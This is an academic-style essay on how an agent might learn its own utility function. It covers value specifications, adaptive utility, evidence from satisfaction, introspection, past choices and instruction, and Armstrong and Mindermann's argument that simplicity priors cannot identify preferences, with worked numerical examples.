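To find the probability of *U* after a history *h*, start by splitting it up by environment:

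P(*U* | *h*) = Σ P(*U* | μ, *h*) × P(μ | *h*), summed over all environments μ

Now assume that the history teaches the agent about its values only by teaching it which environment it is in. Once μ is fixed, *h* adds nothing, and P(*U* | μ, *h*) is just the probability that η gives to *U* in μ. So

P(*U* | *h*) = Σ P(*U* | η, μ) × P(μ | *h*).

By Bayes' rule, the last factor is *w*(μ) P(*h* | μ) divided by the sum of that product over all environments. Suppose three environments remain, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If η makes the doctor's utility function true in the first, the banker's true in the second and the two equally likely in the third, the doctor's function has probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

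This is a likelihood model in another form. Any η implies a prior for each utility function, and a probability for the observations if that function is the true one:

P(*U*) = Σ *w*(μ) P(*U* | η, μ)

P(*h* | *U*) = [Σ *w*(μ) P(*U* | η, μ) P(*h* | μ)] / P(*U*)

Multiply the two together, divide by P(*h*), and the formula for P(*U* | *h*) comes back.

Conversely, any prior P on utility functions and any likelihood model can be expressed using weighted environments and η. Each function *U*, together with the probabilities that the model gives to observations if *U* is true, defines an environment μ_U. This environment has weight P(*U*), and η makes *U* the true function in it. If the model gives the same probabilities under two utility functions, they define the same environment, and η divides its weight between them in proportion to their priors. The posterior on utility functions is the same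 as the one computed directly from the prior and likelihood model.

Vendrov's prior on utility functions more or less survives this change. If the likelihood model is a program of *c* bits, joining it to the program for *U* gives a description of μ_U, so μ_U needs at most about *c* more bits than *U*. The universal prior on environments therefore gives μ_U at least about 2^(−*c*) times the weight that *U* would have on its own. But η may also make *U* true in other environments, whose weights add to *U*'s prior. A complicated utility function can therefore have a higher prior than a simple one if it is true in simpler worlds.

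The repair doesn't provide η itself. Solomonoff's theory lists the environments and weights them, but it doesn't specify which values go with which environment. Somebody has to choose that rule, and it has to cover every environment on the list, including those that contain no people. A designer who wanted to write "whatever the person in front of the camera would endorse" would have to define "person" and "endorse" for arbitrary programs that produce camera images.

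It is also unclear whether η should ever leave the true function uncertain. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* explains that if utility is a function of worlds, as is usually assumed, a complete description of the world leaves no uncertainty about utility, and there are no extra "moral facts" to be unsure of. On that view, η should assign a single function to each complete world. However, an environment in the sense used here only gives probabilities for observations, and two worlds can differ in ways that never affect what the agent observes. If the true utility function depends on those differences, η can only assign probabilities to candidate functions. Suppose it assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to two candidates in the agent's actual environment. The agent can then identify that environment with certainty and still be uncertain which candidate is true, with the same probabilities of 0.6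 and 0.4.

### Dewey's value learners

An earlier proposal, Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), gave the environments no role in fixing values. It defined "value learners", agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that the designer tells them what counts as evidence about it. The designer does this by directly supplying P(*U* | *h*), a rule that gives each candidate utility function a probability after every possible history. According to *value learners and wireheading*, the agent then judges a possible future partly by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that future came about.

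This is more general than a value specification, since every η yields such a rule. But it leaves the commenter's question for the designer to answer. When Everitt and Hutter compare ways of controlling an agent, they likewise list the probability of each utility function given the observations as something the designer of a value learner must specify. That is a large task, because with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are already 4^10, or about a million, histories of ten steps. Any practical rule would have to be a formula, and it would contain, less openly, the same assumptions about evidence as an explicit likelihood model.

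Dewey's format also allows rules that are not learning in any ordinary sense. *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that can bring you a sandwich at the office or at the house. Suppose its designer writes a rule that makes "deliver to the office" the true utility function whenever the drone flies to the office, and "deliver to the house" the true one whenever it flies to the house. The rule gives a definite probability after every history, but the drone finds out nothing about where you want the sandwich. A value specification can't express this rule, because η depends on the environment and not on where the drone chose to fly.

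### Felt satisfaction

The most natural evidence about one's own values is how things feel when one gets them. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) built their theory on this in *Adaptive Utility*. They observe that the usual theory lets new information change a decision maker's probabilities but not her utilities. In their theory, she compares the utility she expected from something with the utility she experiences when she gets it, and revises her beliefs if the two differ.

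In Houlding's notation, θ is the decision maker's unknown state of mind and *u*(*r* | θ) is the utility of a reward *r* if θ is the true state. She has a probability for each θ, and her adaptive utility for *r* is the average of *u*(*r* | θ) weighted by those probabilities. After each decision she receives some utility information *z*. If she knows how probable each value of *z* is under each θ, Bayes' rule gives her new probabilities for θ and therefore a new adaptive utility. Houlding acknowledges that the decision maker must first identify a source of information and a likelihood function, which can be hard.

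Cyert and DeGroot suggested that she might not be able to read a number off her experience, but could tell whether it was better or worse than she had expected. Houlding calls these positive and negative surprises. She can still learn a lot from such a crude signal. Suppose the shopper who has never eaten a banana thinks its utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so she expects 0.5. She eats one and it is better than she expected, so the utility must be between 0.5 and 1, and she now expects 0.75. If the next banana is worse than she expected, the utility must be between 0.5 and 0.75. Each banana halves the range, and after ten she knows the utility to within about a thousandth.

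This requires every banana to be equally good and her feelings to be perfectly reliable. Houlding considers a shopper who can't tell whether the banana she ate was underripe or overripe. Her experience is then a noisy signal of how much she would like a ripe one, and she never becomes certain. She also needs to remember accurately what she expected, and her enjoyment has to depend on the banana, not on how hungry she was.

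*Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), a companion chapter, describes consumption as an investment in information, in which people try different goods and brands partly to find out what they like, and usually end up knowing their utility functions quite precisely. Some shopping data fit this picture. Houlding reports that Erdem and Keane studied three years of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. They assumed that buyers learn about brands through noisy signals from use and advertisements. A model in which buyers sometimes choose a brand to learn about it described the purchases slightly better than one in which they always choose whatever looks best now.

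Erdem and Keane's buyers, however, are uncertain about the detergents, such as how well one prevents colours from fading. As Houlding notes, this differs from not knowing how much one cares about fading. *Preference Discovery* isolates learning about one's own tastes by assuming that the agent already knows the objective features of every good. It also mentions laboratory experiments in which people's choices are unstable at first and settle down with feedback. It calls these experiments only suggestive evidence that people discover their preferences, which seems right because people might also be learning how the experiment works.

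Cyert and DeGroot overstated what the theory can explain. They thought it might explain the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between gambles fit no single utility function. Houlding objects that this would work only if merely being offered the gambles taught people something about their preferences. Cyert and DeGroot also cited fads as a sign that consumers learn what they like, but Houlding thinks fads are more likely to come from real changes in taste. The likelihood model therefore has to include an assumption about whether tastes change. If it assumes they are fixed, someone who tires of a product will appear to have discovered that she never liked it much.

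Satisfaction also has a more basic limit as evidence, because a utility function covers complete histories and people care about things they will never experience, such as how their grandchildren will live after they die. An experience can be evidence about these values only if the likelihood model links them to something the agent does feel. For example, she might take her pleasure in planning a bequest as a sign of how much she values its effects, but that is a further assumption about her psychology.

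### Introspective reports

People also try to find out what they value by thinking about it. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) model this process, which they call axiological refinement. It can include conversation and advice from third parties. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first each sees only two options, sharing it somehow or fighting for all of it, and is indifferent between them. On reflection, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds and the baker that she wants the zest. Sharing could therefore mean a division that suits them both or one that suits neither. London and Mohseni prove that, under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility.

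Their agents use introspection to divide a coarse option into finer ones and discover that they rank these differently, not to choose between complete utility functions they already have in mind. An ideal Bayesian with a universal prior has nothing to discover in this way, since her hypotheses already contain every computable distinction. Without a new observation, thinking longer can't change her probabilities. Reflection helps real people because they have not worked out the consequences of what they already believe, and Bayes' rule alone doesn't describe how they do so.

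Introspection can still be evidence if the agent treats its result as an observation, such as "when I asked myself, I seemed to care more about helping people than about money". She then needs to know how likely she would be to have that impression under each utility function. Suppose 90% of people who care more about helping would have this impression, but so would 80% of those who don't, because the belief is flattering. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so it would take about six independent impressions to double the odds that she cares more about helping. Asking herself the same question six times in one evening wouldn't provide them, since anything that misled her the first time would probably mislead her again.

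### One's own past choices

A person can also look back at what she chose and infer what she wanted. Researchers who build artificial agents rely heavily on this kind of evidence, but their agents learn from someone else's choices. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a common likelihood model in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the option with the highest reward.

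Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this one model can cover many kinds of behaviour. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses among the ways of doing it, and someone who compares two outcomes chooses between them. Someone who pushes a robot away or switches it off chooses between what the robot was doing and what it will do instead. In each case, the modeller has to decide which alternatives the person had, and the formula then gives the likelihood.

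The strength of the evidence depends on β, which represents how well the student is assumed to choose. Suppose she chose a hospital job over a bank job, and the hospital job was better by one unit under one utility function and worse by one unit under another. The likelihood ratio is then *e*^β. Her choice multiplies the odds of the first function over the second by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 20 at β = 3, and it leaves them unchanged at β = 0.

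*Agents and Devices* (2018) models an agent that usually takes a best action according to its utility function but sometimes makes an error. Instead of fixing the error rate in advance, it counts how often the agent took a best action and averages over a prior on that rate. This is more cautious, but it still assumes that errors have no pattern. If the student took the hospital job because her mother insisted, a model of random errors will count that choice as evidence about her own values. The same choices can also fit many different combinations of values and decision habits.

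In the formula with η, a history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations, but the actions don't automatically count as evidence. Armstrong and colleagues show that the probability of a history is the product of two parts, one for the actions, which depends only on the policy, and one for the observations, which depends on the environment. The first part is the same for every environment, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. An agent that knows its own policy therefore learns nothing from watching itself follow that policy. For past choices to count, the agent has to treat its earlier self as part of the environment, much as it would treat another person, and use the choices as observations of that earlier self's behavior.

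### Instruction by others

The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example assumes that a parent says "doctor" with probability 1 if the doctor's utility function is the true one, and with probability 0 otherwise. A less trusting child might think that each parent gives the right answer 80% of the time. One parent saying "doctor" then multiplies the odds of the doctor's function by four, and a second, independent "doctor" multiplies them by four again, for a total factor of sixteen. If the parents agreed on their answer beforehand, the second answer adds no evidence. If they would say "doctor" to any child, neither answer is evidence.

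A parent's reliability as a source of evidence about a utility function depends on what makes that function the true one. If a designer stipulates that an artificial agent's true function is whatever its user wants, the user's instructions are clearly evidence about that function, though she may express herself badly. To be reliable about a person's utility function, an adviser has to know something about that person or about similar people.

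Other people can also provide such evidence without giving any advice. In an example of Houlding's, a cake shop sells either carrot cake or sponge cake each day. If the owner picks at random, a customer learns nothing about her tastes from seeing which cake is on sale. But if he is good at guessing what that day's customers will prefer, and she doesn't know which cake she likes better, finding carrot cake on sale gives her some evidence that she prefers it, even though she hasn't tasted anything or introspected. The observation is evidence only because it is more probable under one utility function than under the other.

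### How much experience it takes to overcome a simpler rival

Suppose two candidate utility functions have programs of 10 and 13 bits. The likelihood model adds the same number of bits to each, so it doesn't affect the odds. The shorter function therefore starts ahead by 2^3, or 8, to 1. After each trial, such as a day in a new job, the agent feels either satisfied or not. The probability of feeling satisfied is 0.5 if the shorter function is the true one and 0.8 if the longer one is.

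Each "satisfied" multiplies the odds in favour of the longer function by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each "not satisfied" multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It is convenient to take logarithms to base 2, because the evidence then adds up in the same units as program length. If the longer function is true, the average evidence for it per trial is

0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.542 − 0.264 ≈ 0.28 bits.

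The longer function starts 3 bits behind, so it takes on average about 3/0.28, or 11, trials to bring the odds to even. After 11 trials with nine satisfied days, the longer function is slightly ahead, at about 11 to 8, but with eight it is still behind, at roughly 1 to 3. Reaching 95% confidence in the longer function typically takes about 26 trials.

Each extra bit of program length therefore takes about 3.6 trials to overcome, so a function 100 bits longer than its rival would need about 360. The number of trials depends on how informative the signal is. If the probabilities of "satisfied" were 0.5 and 0.55, each trial would provide only about 0.007 bits on average, and overcoming the original 3-bit gap would take over 400 trials.

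If both functions give "satisfied" the same probability, the odds stay at 8 to 1 however many trials there are, and the agent remains 89% confident in the shorter function even if it is false. The choice of universal machine then has a permanent effect too. If another agent had the same experiences but used a machine on which the two program lengths were swapped, it would be 89% confident in the other function, and no amount of data would make the two agents agree.

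An incorrect likelihood model can mislead an agent more than an uninformative one. Suppose the shorter function is true, but the job is new and novelty makes the agent feel satisfied on 80% of days. If its likelihood model ignores novelty, each day gives it an average of 0.28 bits of evidence for the wrong function, and after about a month it will probably be very confident in that function.

The agent could also try to learn the likelihoods by extending the universal prior to pairs of a utility function and a likelihood model. The data would then favour the pairs that predict satisfaction on 80% of days. One such pair combines the longer function with the original likelihoods, and another combines the shorter function with likelihoods that allow for novelty. If the two pairs give every observation the same probability, the agent will always favour the one with the shorter program.

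## Can behaviour and a preference for simplicity reveal the true utility function?

When two explanations of a person's experience predict the same observations, a universal prior favours the one with the shorter program. This is helpful if the shorter explanation is usually the true one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that simplicity is not enough to work out what a person wants, even if the learner already knows what she would do in every possible situation. The learner could be an outside observer or the person herself, looking back at her own conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove most of the steps, but the last is a conjecture, and it is more convincing for people than for some machines.

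### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann model the person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all her skill, ignorance and bias. The pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose a student has two states, morning and evening, and two actions, study and play. She studies every morning and plays every evening. At least five pairs produce this policy:

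| Pair | What the planner does | Morning rewards (study, play) | Evening rewards (study, play) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-willed | Takes the best action in the morning and the worst in the evening | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Weak-willed, flipped | Takes the worst action in the morning and the best in the evening | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Indifferent | Studies in the morning and plays in the evening, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
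| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |

Most people who know the student would choose the first pair, in which she wants to study all day but gives in to temptation in the evening. In the flipped pair, she dislikes studying. The last three pairs are degenerate because anyone can build them for any policy without learning anything about the person. The indifferent student wants nothing, the greedy one wants to do exactly what she does, and the anti-greedy one fails at everything.

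The indifferent planner also proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that every reward function fits every policy, because it returns π whatever *R* is. In the student's case, if each reward can only be 0 or 1, there are 16 reward functions. There are four policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners return the student's policy. A learner that gives all planners equal weight therefore finds her behaviour equally probable under all 16 reward functions, so observing it doesn't change the learner's probabilities for them.

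This ignorance can make an agent earn less reward than the best policy would, and the shortfall is called the policy's regret. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that if there is no limit on how an agent's sensors can falsify rewards, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose an assistant spends each of ten days helping the student either study or play, and a day of the right help is worth 1 and a day of the wrong help 0. If the assistant helps her study on *k* days, its regret is 10 − *k* if she values study and *k* if she values play. These add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5, half the maximum.

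Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to behaviour by treating a person's policy as a corrupted version of the best one. However, the result concerns the worst case. An assistant with good reason to think that the student values study can do much better on average, so a simplicity prior would solve the problem if it supplied such a reason.

### Two milder ambiguities

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already distinguished two other reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward function. One is representational. As with utility functions, changing the zero or unit of a reward function makes no difference, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same incentives. This is harmless, except that a constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out.

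The other reason is experimental. Two reward functions may recommend the same actions in one environment and different actions in another. If a graduate takes a hospital job over a bank job and the hospital is also closer to her home, her choice doesn't show whether she cares about medicine or a short commute. Moving the bank next door would help separate the two. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can rearrange the environment at will can identify any non-constant reward function to any desired precision, up to the choice of zero and unit. The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision.

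Their proof assumes that the person always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. In their setting, more experiments don't help, because the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Why the degenerate pairs are short

A universal prior favours planner-reward pairs with shorter descriptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it barely penalises odd constructions such as the anti-greedy student.

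Suppose the shortest description of a person's policy π takes a million bits. Any compatible pair can be turned into a description of π by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function. If that instruction takes 20 bits, every compatible pair takes at least 999,980 bits. The indifferent pair can be built from the description of π by adding a wrapper that ignores its input and returns π, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. If these additions take 50 bits, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,050 bits, which is within 70 bits of the shortest compatible pair.

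The greedy pair needs a loop that finds the action with the highest reward, and a reward function that returns 1 if the action is the one π would take and 0 otherwise. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs. Minus signs can also flip any other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so applying −*p* to −*R* produces the original policy. A pair in which someone loves her children is therefore almost the same length as one in which she hates them and always acts against her wishes.

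These results require a condition on the programming language, because someone could design a language that makes the sensible pair far shorter than all the others. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if turning any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or flipping its signs, adds at most *c* bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the shortest compatible pair, and that any pair is within *c* bits of its flipped version. They argue informally but convincingly that *c* is small for ordinary languages, since the operations are a loop, a comparison and a change of sign.

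Two pairs can be close in length but far apart in probability, because the prior halves for each extra bit. A pair that is 70 bits longer than another starts about 10^21 times less probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the degenerate pairs could have a negligible share of the probability even though they are "among the shortest" in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Likewise, if the two extra minus signs in the flipped pair add ten bits, the prior favours the unflipped pair by about 1,000 to 1. Another universal machine might favour the flipped pair, though, and no observation of behaviour would correct the mistake. The conclusion that the prior favours degenerate pairs therefore also requires the sensible pair to be substantially longer than the degenerate ones.

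### Is the sensible pair longer?

This step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture. They offer three arguments for it, which they describe as mostly qualitative because "sensible" has no formal definition.

The first is that human bias is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A sensible pair has to specify how strong anchoring is in each case, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already contains this information, because it specifies what the person would pay in every situation. So the intricacy of bias makes the sensible pair long, but not longer than the policy.

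The second argument is that the sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks. The post *toy model of preference bias and extra information* illustrates this with an auction. A woman bids €50 for milk chocolate after the announcer mentions the number 60, and €30 after he mentions 0. Her bids for dark chocolate are €40 and €20 respectively. Perhaps she values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and anchoring moves her bids by €10. Or perhaps she has no bias and enjoys naming numbers close to ones she has just heard. She might even prefer dark chocolate, but bid €10 more for anything described as "sweet" and €10 less for anything "sour". The post lists six such combinations of bias and preference. If all six are equally probable, identifying the right one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information beyond the bids.

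However, the six options are not equally probable under a universal prior. Many different programs would generate the bids, so each of them contains information that the bids lack. If the shortest one happens to consist of the woman's real preferences and real biases, the extra information doesn't make it any longer than it must be to generate the bids. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and even with the order of survey questions, shows that people disagree about which pair is sensible, but not that the right pair is long.

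Their third argument is that people have looked for thousands of years for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one. This is some evidence that no obvious way exists, but nobody has searched through programs in order of length.

All three arguments would also count against using simplicity in physics. The laws of nature and the initial conditions together imply a complete record of events. So do an empty initial state and a "law" that specifies the whole record, and this degenerate version is at most slightly longer than the shortest description of the record. Few physicists would infer that the real laws must be longer than the degenerate version.

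The conjecture is probably false for some artificial agents. A chess program that consists of a search procedure and a definition of checkmate is far shorter than a list of moves for every position. The shortest description of its policy may well be the sensible pair, since the indifferent pair would have to contain the same code plus a wrapper. People are different because evolution did not build the brain out of a planner and a separate reward function. The shortest program for a person's behaviour is probably something like a simulation of their neurons, and marking some parts of it as values and others as mistakes would take additional bits. This seems a better reason to believe the conjecture than the three arguments above, though it is not a proof either.

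### Other kinds of simplicity

Some critics suggest measuring simplicity differently, for example with a prior that penalises slow programs as well as long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy it contains. The greedy planner is slower because it has to run the policy once for each available action to determine which one earns the reward. But if it has access to the reward function's code, it can extract the policy and run it only once.

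Penalising only the planner's length, or only the reward function's, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. One could instead require the two parts to be about equally complex, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in half of the states with the greedy pair in the other half can still meet that requirement.

### Priors that favour competent planners

People generally get some of what they want, so one could favour planners that are good at maximising whatever reward function they are given. This counts against the indifferent, anti-greedy and flipped pairs, but not against a perfectly rational planner combined with the greedy pair's reward function. That combination also fits any behaviour, because a person gets the maximum reward for whatever she does. If we assumed only that people are competent, we could conclude that someone who smokes every day while wishing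 to quit has exactly what she wants.

Simplicity is more useful once the planner is fixed. Suppose the planner takes the best action 95% of the time, and a woman smokes every day. A reward function on which smoking is a mistake gives each day's smoking a probability of 5%, while one on which smoking is the best choice gives it 95%. Each day provides log₂ 19, or about 4.2, bits of evidence that she values smoking. If adding "values smoking" to her reward function takes 100 bits, the evidence outweighs the extra length after 24 days. The learner can therefore ignore occasional mistakes, but it will infer a goal from any bias that persists.

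*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) avoids this by allowing a small family of imperfect planners. An agent in its model may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. An agent that discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't allow for this inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, because on some routes it passes the doughnut shop and may give in to temptation. In a related experiment, 120 people judged explanations of an agent's route and also gave the highest ratings to those that involved temptation. The method succeeds here because the researchers chose the family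 of planners and included none that deliberately seeks the worst outcome, so the flipped pairs never arise.

*Agents and Devices* compares two hypotheses about a moving object. It may be a device, which reacts directly to whatever is in front of it, or an agent, which heads for one of four balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. Although another object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, the odds that it was an agent were still nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by reacting to walls.

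This approach includes the indifferent pair as an explicit alternative, since a device is a policy without a goal. But the experiments consider only four goals. According to the paper, under a Solomonoff prior on devices, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter to the description. If the interpreter is 70 bits long, no amount of behaviour can improve the odds in favour of agency by more than a factor of about 10^21, and how much of that improvement is possible depends on the universal machine.

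Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses Bayes' rule to infer the utility functions of physical objects. The paper models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, and an object as a pattern of cells. The probability that an object has utility function *u* is proportional to the prior probability of *u* times the probability that an approximately rational agent trying to maximise *u* would have chosen that object. Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's prior. Goals that nearly any object would serve get little support, because the agent could have chosen so many other objects. For a stone, the most probable utility function should be one that is indifferent to everything.

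Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning also counts against relying on the prior to penalise contrived functions, such as one that values only the existence of this exact object. Suppose a sensible function takes 200 bits, and an agent maximising it would choose this exact object with a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). If a program can calculate that probability, the function and the probability together give a description of the object in about 1,000,200 bits. The contrived function needs only this description and a short wrapper, and it makes the choice of the object nearly certain. Counting both a function's length and how improbable it makes the object, the contrived function is therefore never more than a fixed number of bits worse than the sensible one, however complicated the object is. Oesterheld says that there is no "actual" utility function behind the probabilities. Accepting this is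 consistent, but it means giving up on learning which function is the true one.

### Looking inside

Two pairs that produce the same behaviour may still correspond to different mechanisms. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call is consistent with both. One could tell them apart by seeing whether her program estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are above or below one half.

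This is evidence, since the hypotheses now give different probabilities to what an observer would find inside. But the observer has to know that a certain variable represents the chance of winning. *Learning human preferences* describes a case where someone has an agent's full code with all the labels removed, and tries to decide which modules are its beliefs, its preferences and its action selector. Many labellings fit the same diagram. A simplicity prior again tends to favour the indifferent planner, in which the action selector takes up almost the whole agent, because this avoids specifying boundaries between the modules. One commenter objected that preferences may not be a module, but only a function that onlookers calculate from the agent's parameters.

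In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) treat a system's physical states as representing beliefs, and require those beliefs to update by Bayes' theorem as the states change. This further constraint rules out arbitrary interpretations, though several may remain.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are claims about the planner or the reward function that the learner can't derive from observation. People must share many of these assumptions, they argue, since people often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. One example is "Preferences change more slowly than beliefs". *Anchoring vs Taste* proposes a more detailed assumption, that an influence on someone's choice is a bias if it bypasses her model of the situation, and probably a preference if it passes through that model. By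 this rule, a person's response to an irrelevant number is a bias and her liking for nuts is a preference. Both classifications are reversed for an imaginary agent that behaves identically but whose model includes the number and leaves out the nuts.

A normative assumption is part of the value specification η, which a universal prior on environments does not provide. The assumption can be short, such as "The true function is the one she would describe after a year of calm reflection", and a learner that knows her whole policy can work out what she would say. But it is hard to justify that rule over its rivals and to specify what counts as calm reflection. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a learner that already understands human concepts might need little more than an instruction to take a body of psychological research as roughly true.

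### Can an agent escape by studying itself?

A person can't avoid this problem by asking herself what she wants, because her answer is another piece of behaviour, and the degenerate pairs fit it equally well. If the student says every night that she wishes she had studied, the greedy pair gives her a reward for saying so. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) note that people often don't state what they really want, so taking her at her word is itself a normative assumption. Her answer may also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

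She also has feelings that an observer can't see, and these help if she assumes that satisfaction is a sign of getting what she values. On a flipped pair, she would have the same feelings, but satisfaction would accompany exactly the things she disvalues. Hardly anyone could take this possibility seriously about herself, but she dismisses it because she already treats satisfaction as a sign of value before any calculation, not because the flipped program is longer.

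An artificial agent that can read its own source code is in a similar position. It may find a function that its planner maximises, and if "its utility function" just means that function, it has its answer. A person also has her answer if her utility function is whatever describes her dispositions to choose, because bias then cannot make her choices depart from her values. But if the designer stipulated that the true function is the one that matches a user's wishes, the agent can find the answer in its code only if the code also contains a rule for inferring those wishes from what the user does.

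## How should an agent act while unsure what it values?

An agent often has to act before it knows its utility function. A student must accept or decline a university place by a deadline, and a machine that serves someone may have to act before it has worked out what she wants. *Learning What to Value* gives a rule for choosing in the meantime. The rule is for value learners, agents whose designer supplies a probability for each utility function after every history.

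### Dewey's rule

Suppose the agent has history *h* and is considering an action. It lists every complete history *h′* that might follow and gives each one the score

V(*h′*) = Σ P(*U* | *h′*) × *U*(*h′*), summed over the candidate utility functions.

It then averages these scores, weighting each by the probability of *h′* given the action, and takes the action with the highest average. The scores use the probabilities the agent would have at the end of *h′* rather than its current ones.

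To see why this matters, suppose this time that you are equally likely to be at the office or at home, and your location determines the sandwich drone's true utility function. Delivering the sandwich to the right building has a utility of 10, and delivering it to the wrong one has a utility of 0. The drone can find out where you are before it sets off, but doing so lowers its utility by 1.

If the drone scores every future with today's probabilities, flying to either building is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Checking first is worth only 4, because checking subtracts 1 and flying to the office would still score 5 even after the drone learned that you were there. Under Dewey's rule, the drone takes into account that it will know the right function after checking. It will then make a delivery worth 10 wherever you are, so checking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

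Today's probabilities give the same answer if the drone uses them properly. With probability 0.5 you are at the office, the check reveals this, and the drone ends up with 9. The same is true for home. The two calculations agree because P(*h′*) × P(*U* | *h′*) = P(*U*) × P(*h′* | *U*), as long as P(*U* | *h′*) comes from Bayes' rule and the drone can't influence it just by choosing where to fly. The mistake was to treat the result of the check as unrelated to the true function.

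V gives every complete history a number, so V is itself a utility function. An agent certain from the start that V was its utility function would make exactly the same choices as the uncertain agent. Uncertainty can make an agent ask questions and act cautiously, but an agent with V as its fixed goal would do the same.

The rule needs complete histories, and looking only a fixed distance ahead can put an agent in conflict with its future self. Suppose someone always plans exactly three years ahead. She takes out a loan due in four years, intending to enjoy the money. Next year the repayment will fall within her three-year window, and she will start saving for it. By her present standard, saving interferes with her plan to enjoy the money, so she has a reason to prevent her future self from doing it.

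### When is a test worth its cost?

Suppose our student gives probability 0.6 to the doctor's utility function and 0.4 to the banker's. For now, we assume the two functions share a scale.

| Career | If the doctor's function is true | If the banker's function is true | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Banking | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

If she has to choose now, she chooses medicine, with an expected utility of 6. Suppose she could learn for certain which function is hers by spending a summer on a hospital ward. She would then choose medicine with probability 0.6 and banking with probability 0.4, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The summer raises her expected utility by 3.2, so she should take it if its drawbacks would lower her utility by less than that.

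A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose the summer points to the right function only 80% of the time. There is a 56% chance that it points to medicine, which raises the probability of the doctor's function to about 86% and makes medicine worth 8.57. Otherwise that probability falls to about 27%, and she switches to banking, worth 6.91. The average is 7.84, so this summer is worth 1.84.

The two careers are equally good when the doctor's function has a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. A test is worth something only if at least one result would move her probability across that threshold. Had she started at 90%, a discouraging summer would have left her at 69%. She would still have chosen medicine, so the test would have been worthless even though it would have changed her beliefs.

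London and Mohseni trace the general result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. Among other conditions, the theorem requires that the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. That condition can fail when other people react to what the agent does. For example, an employer might withdraw the banking offer on hearing that the student wants to try medicine first.

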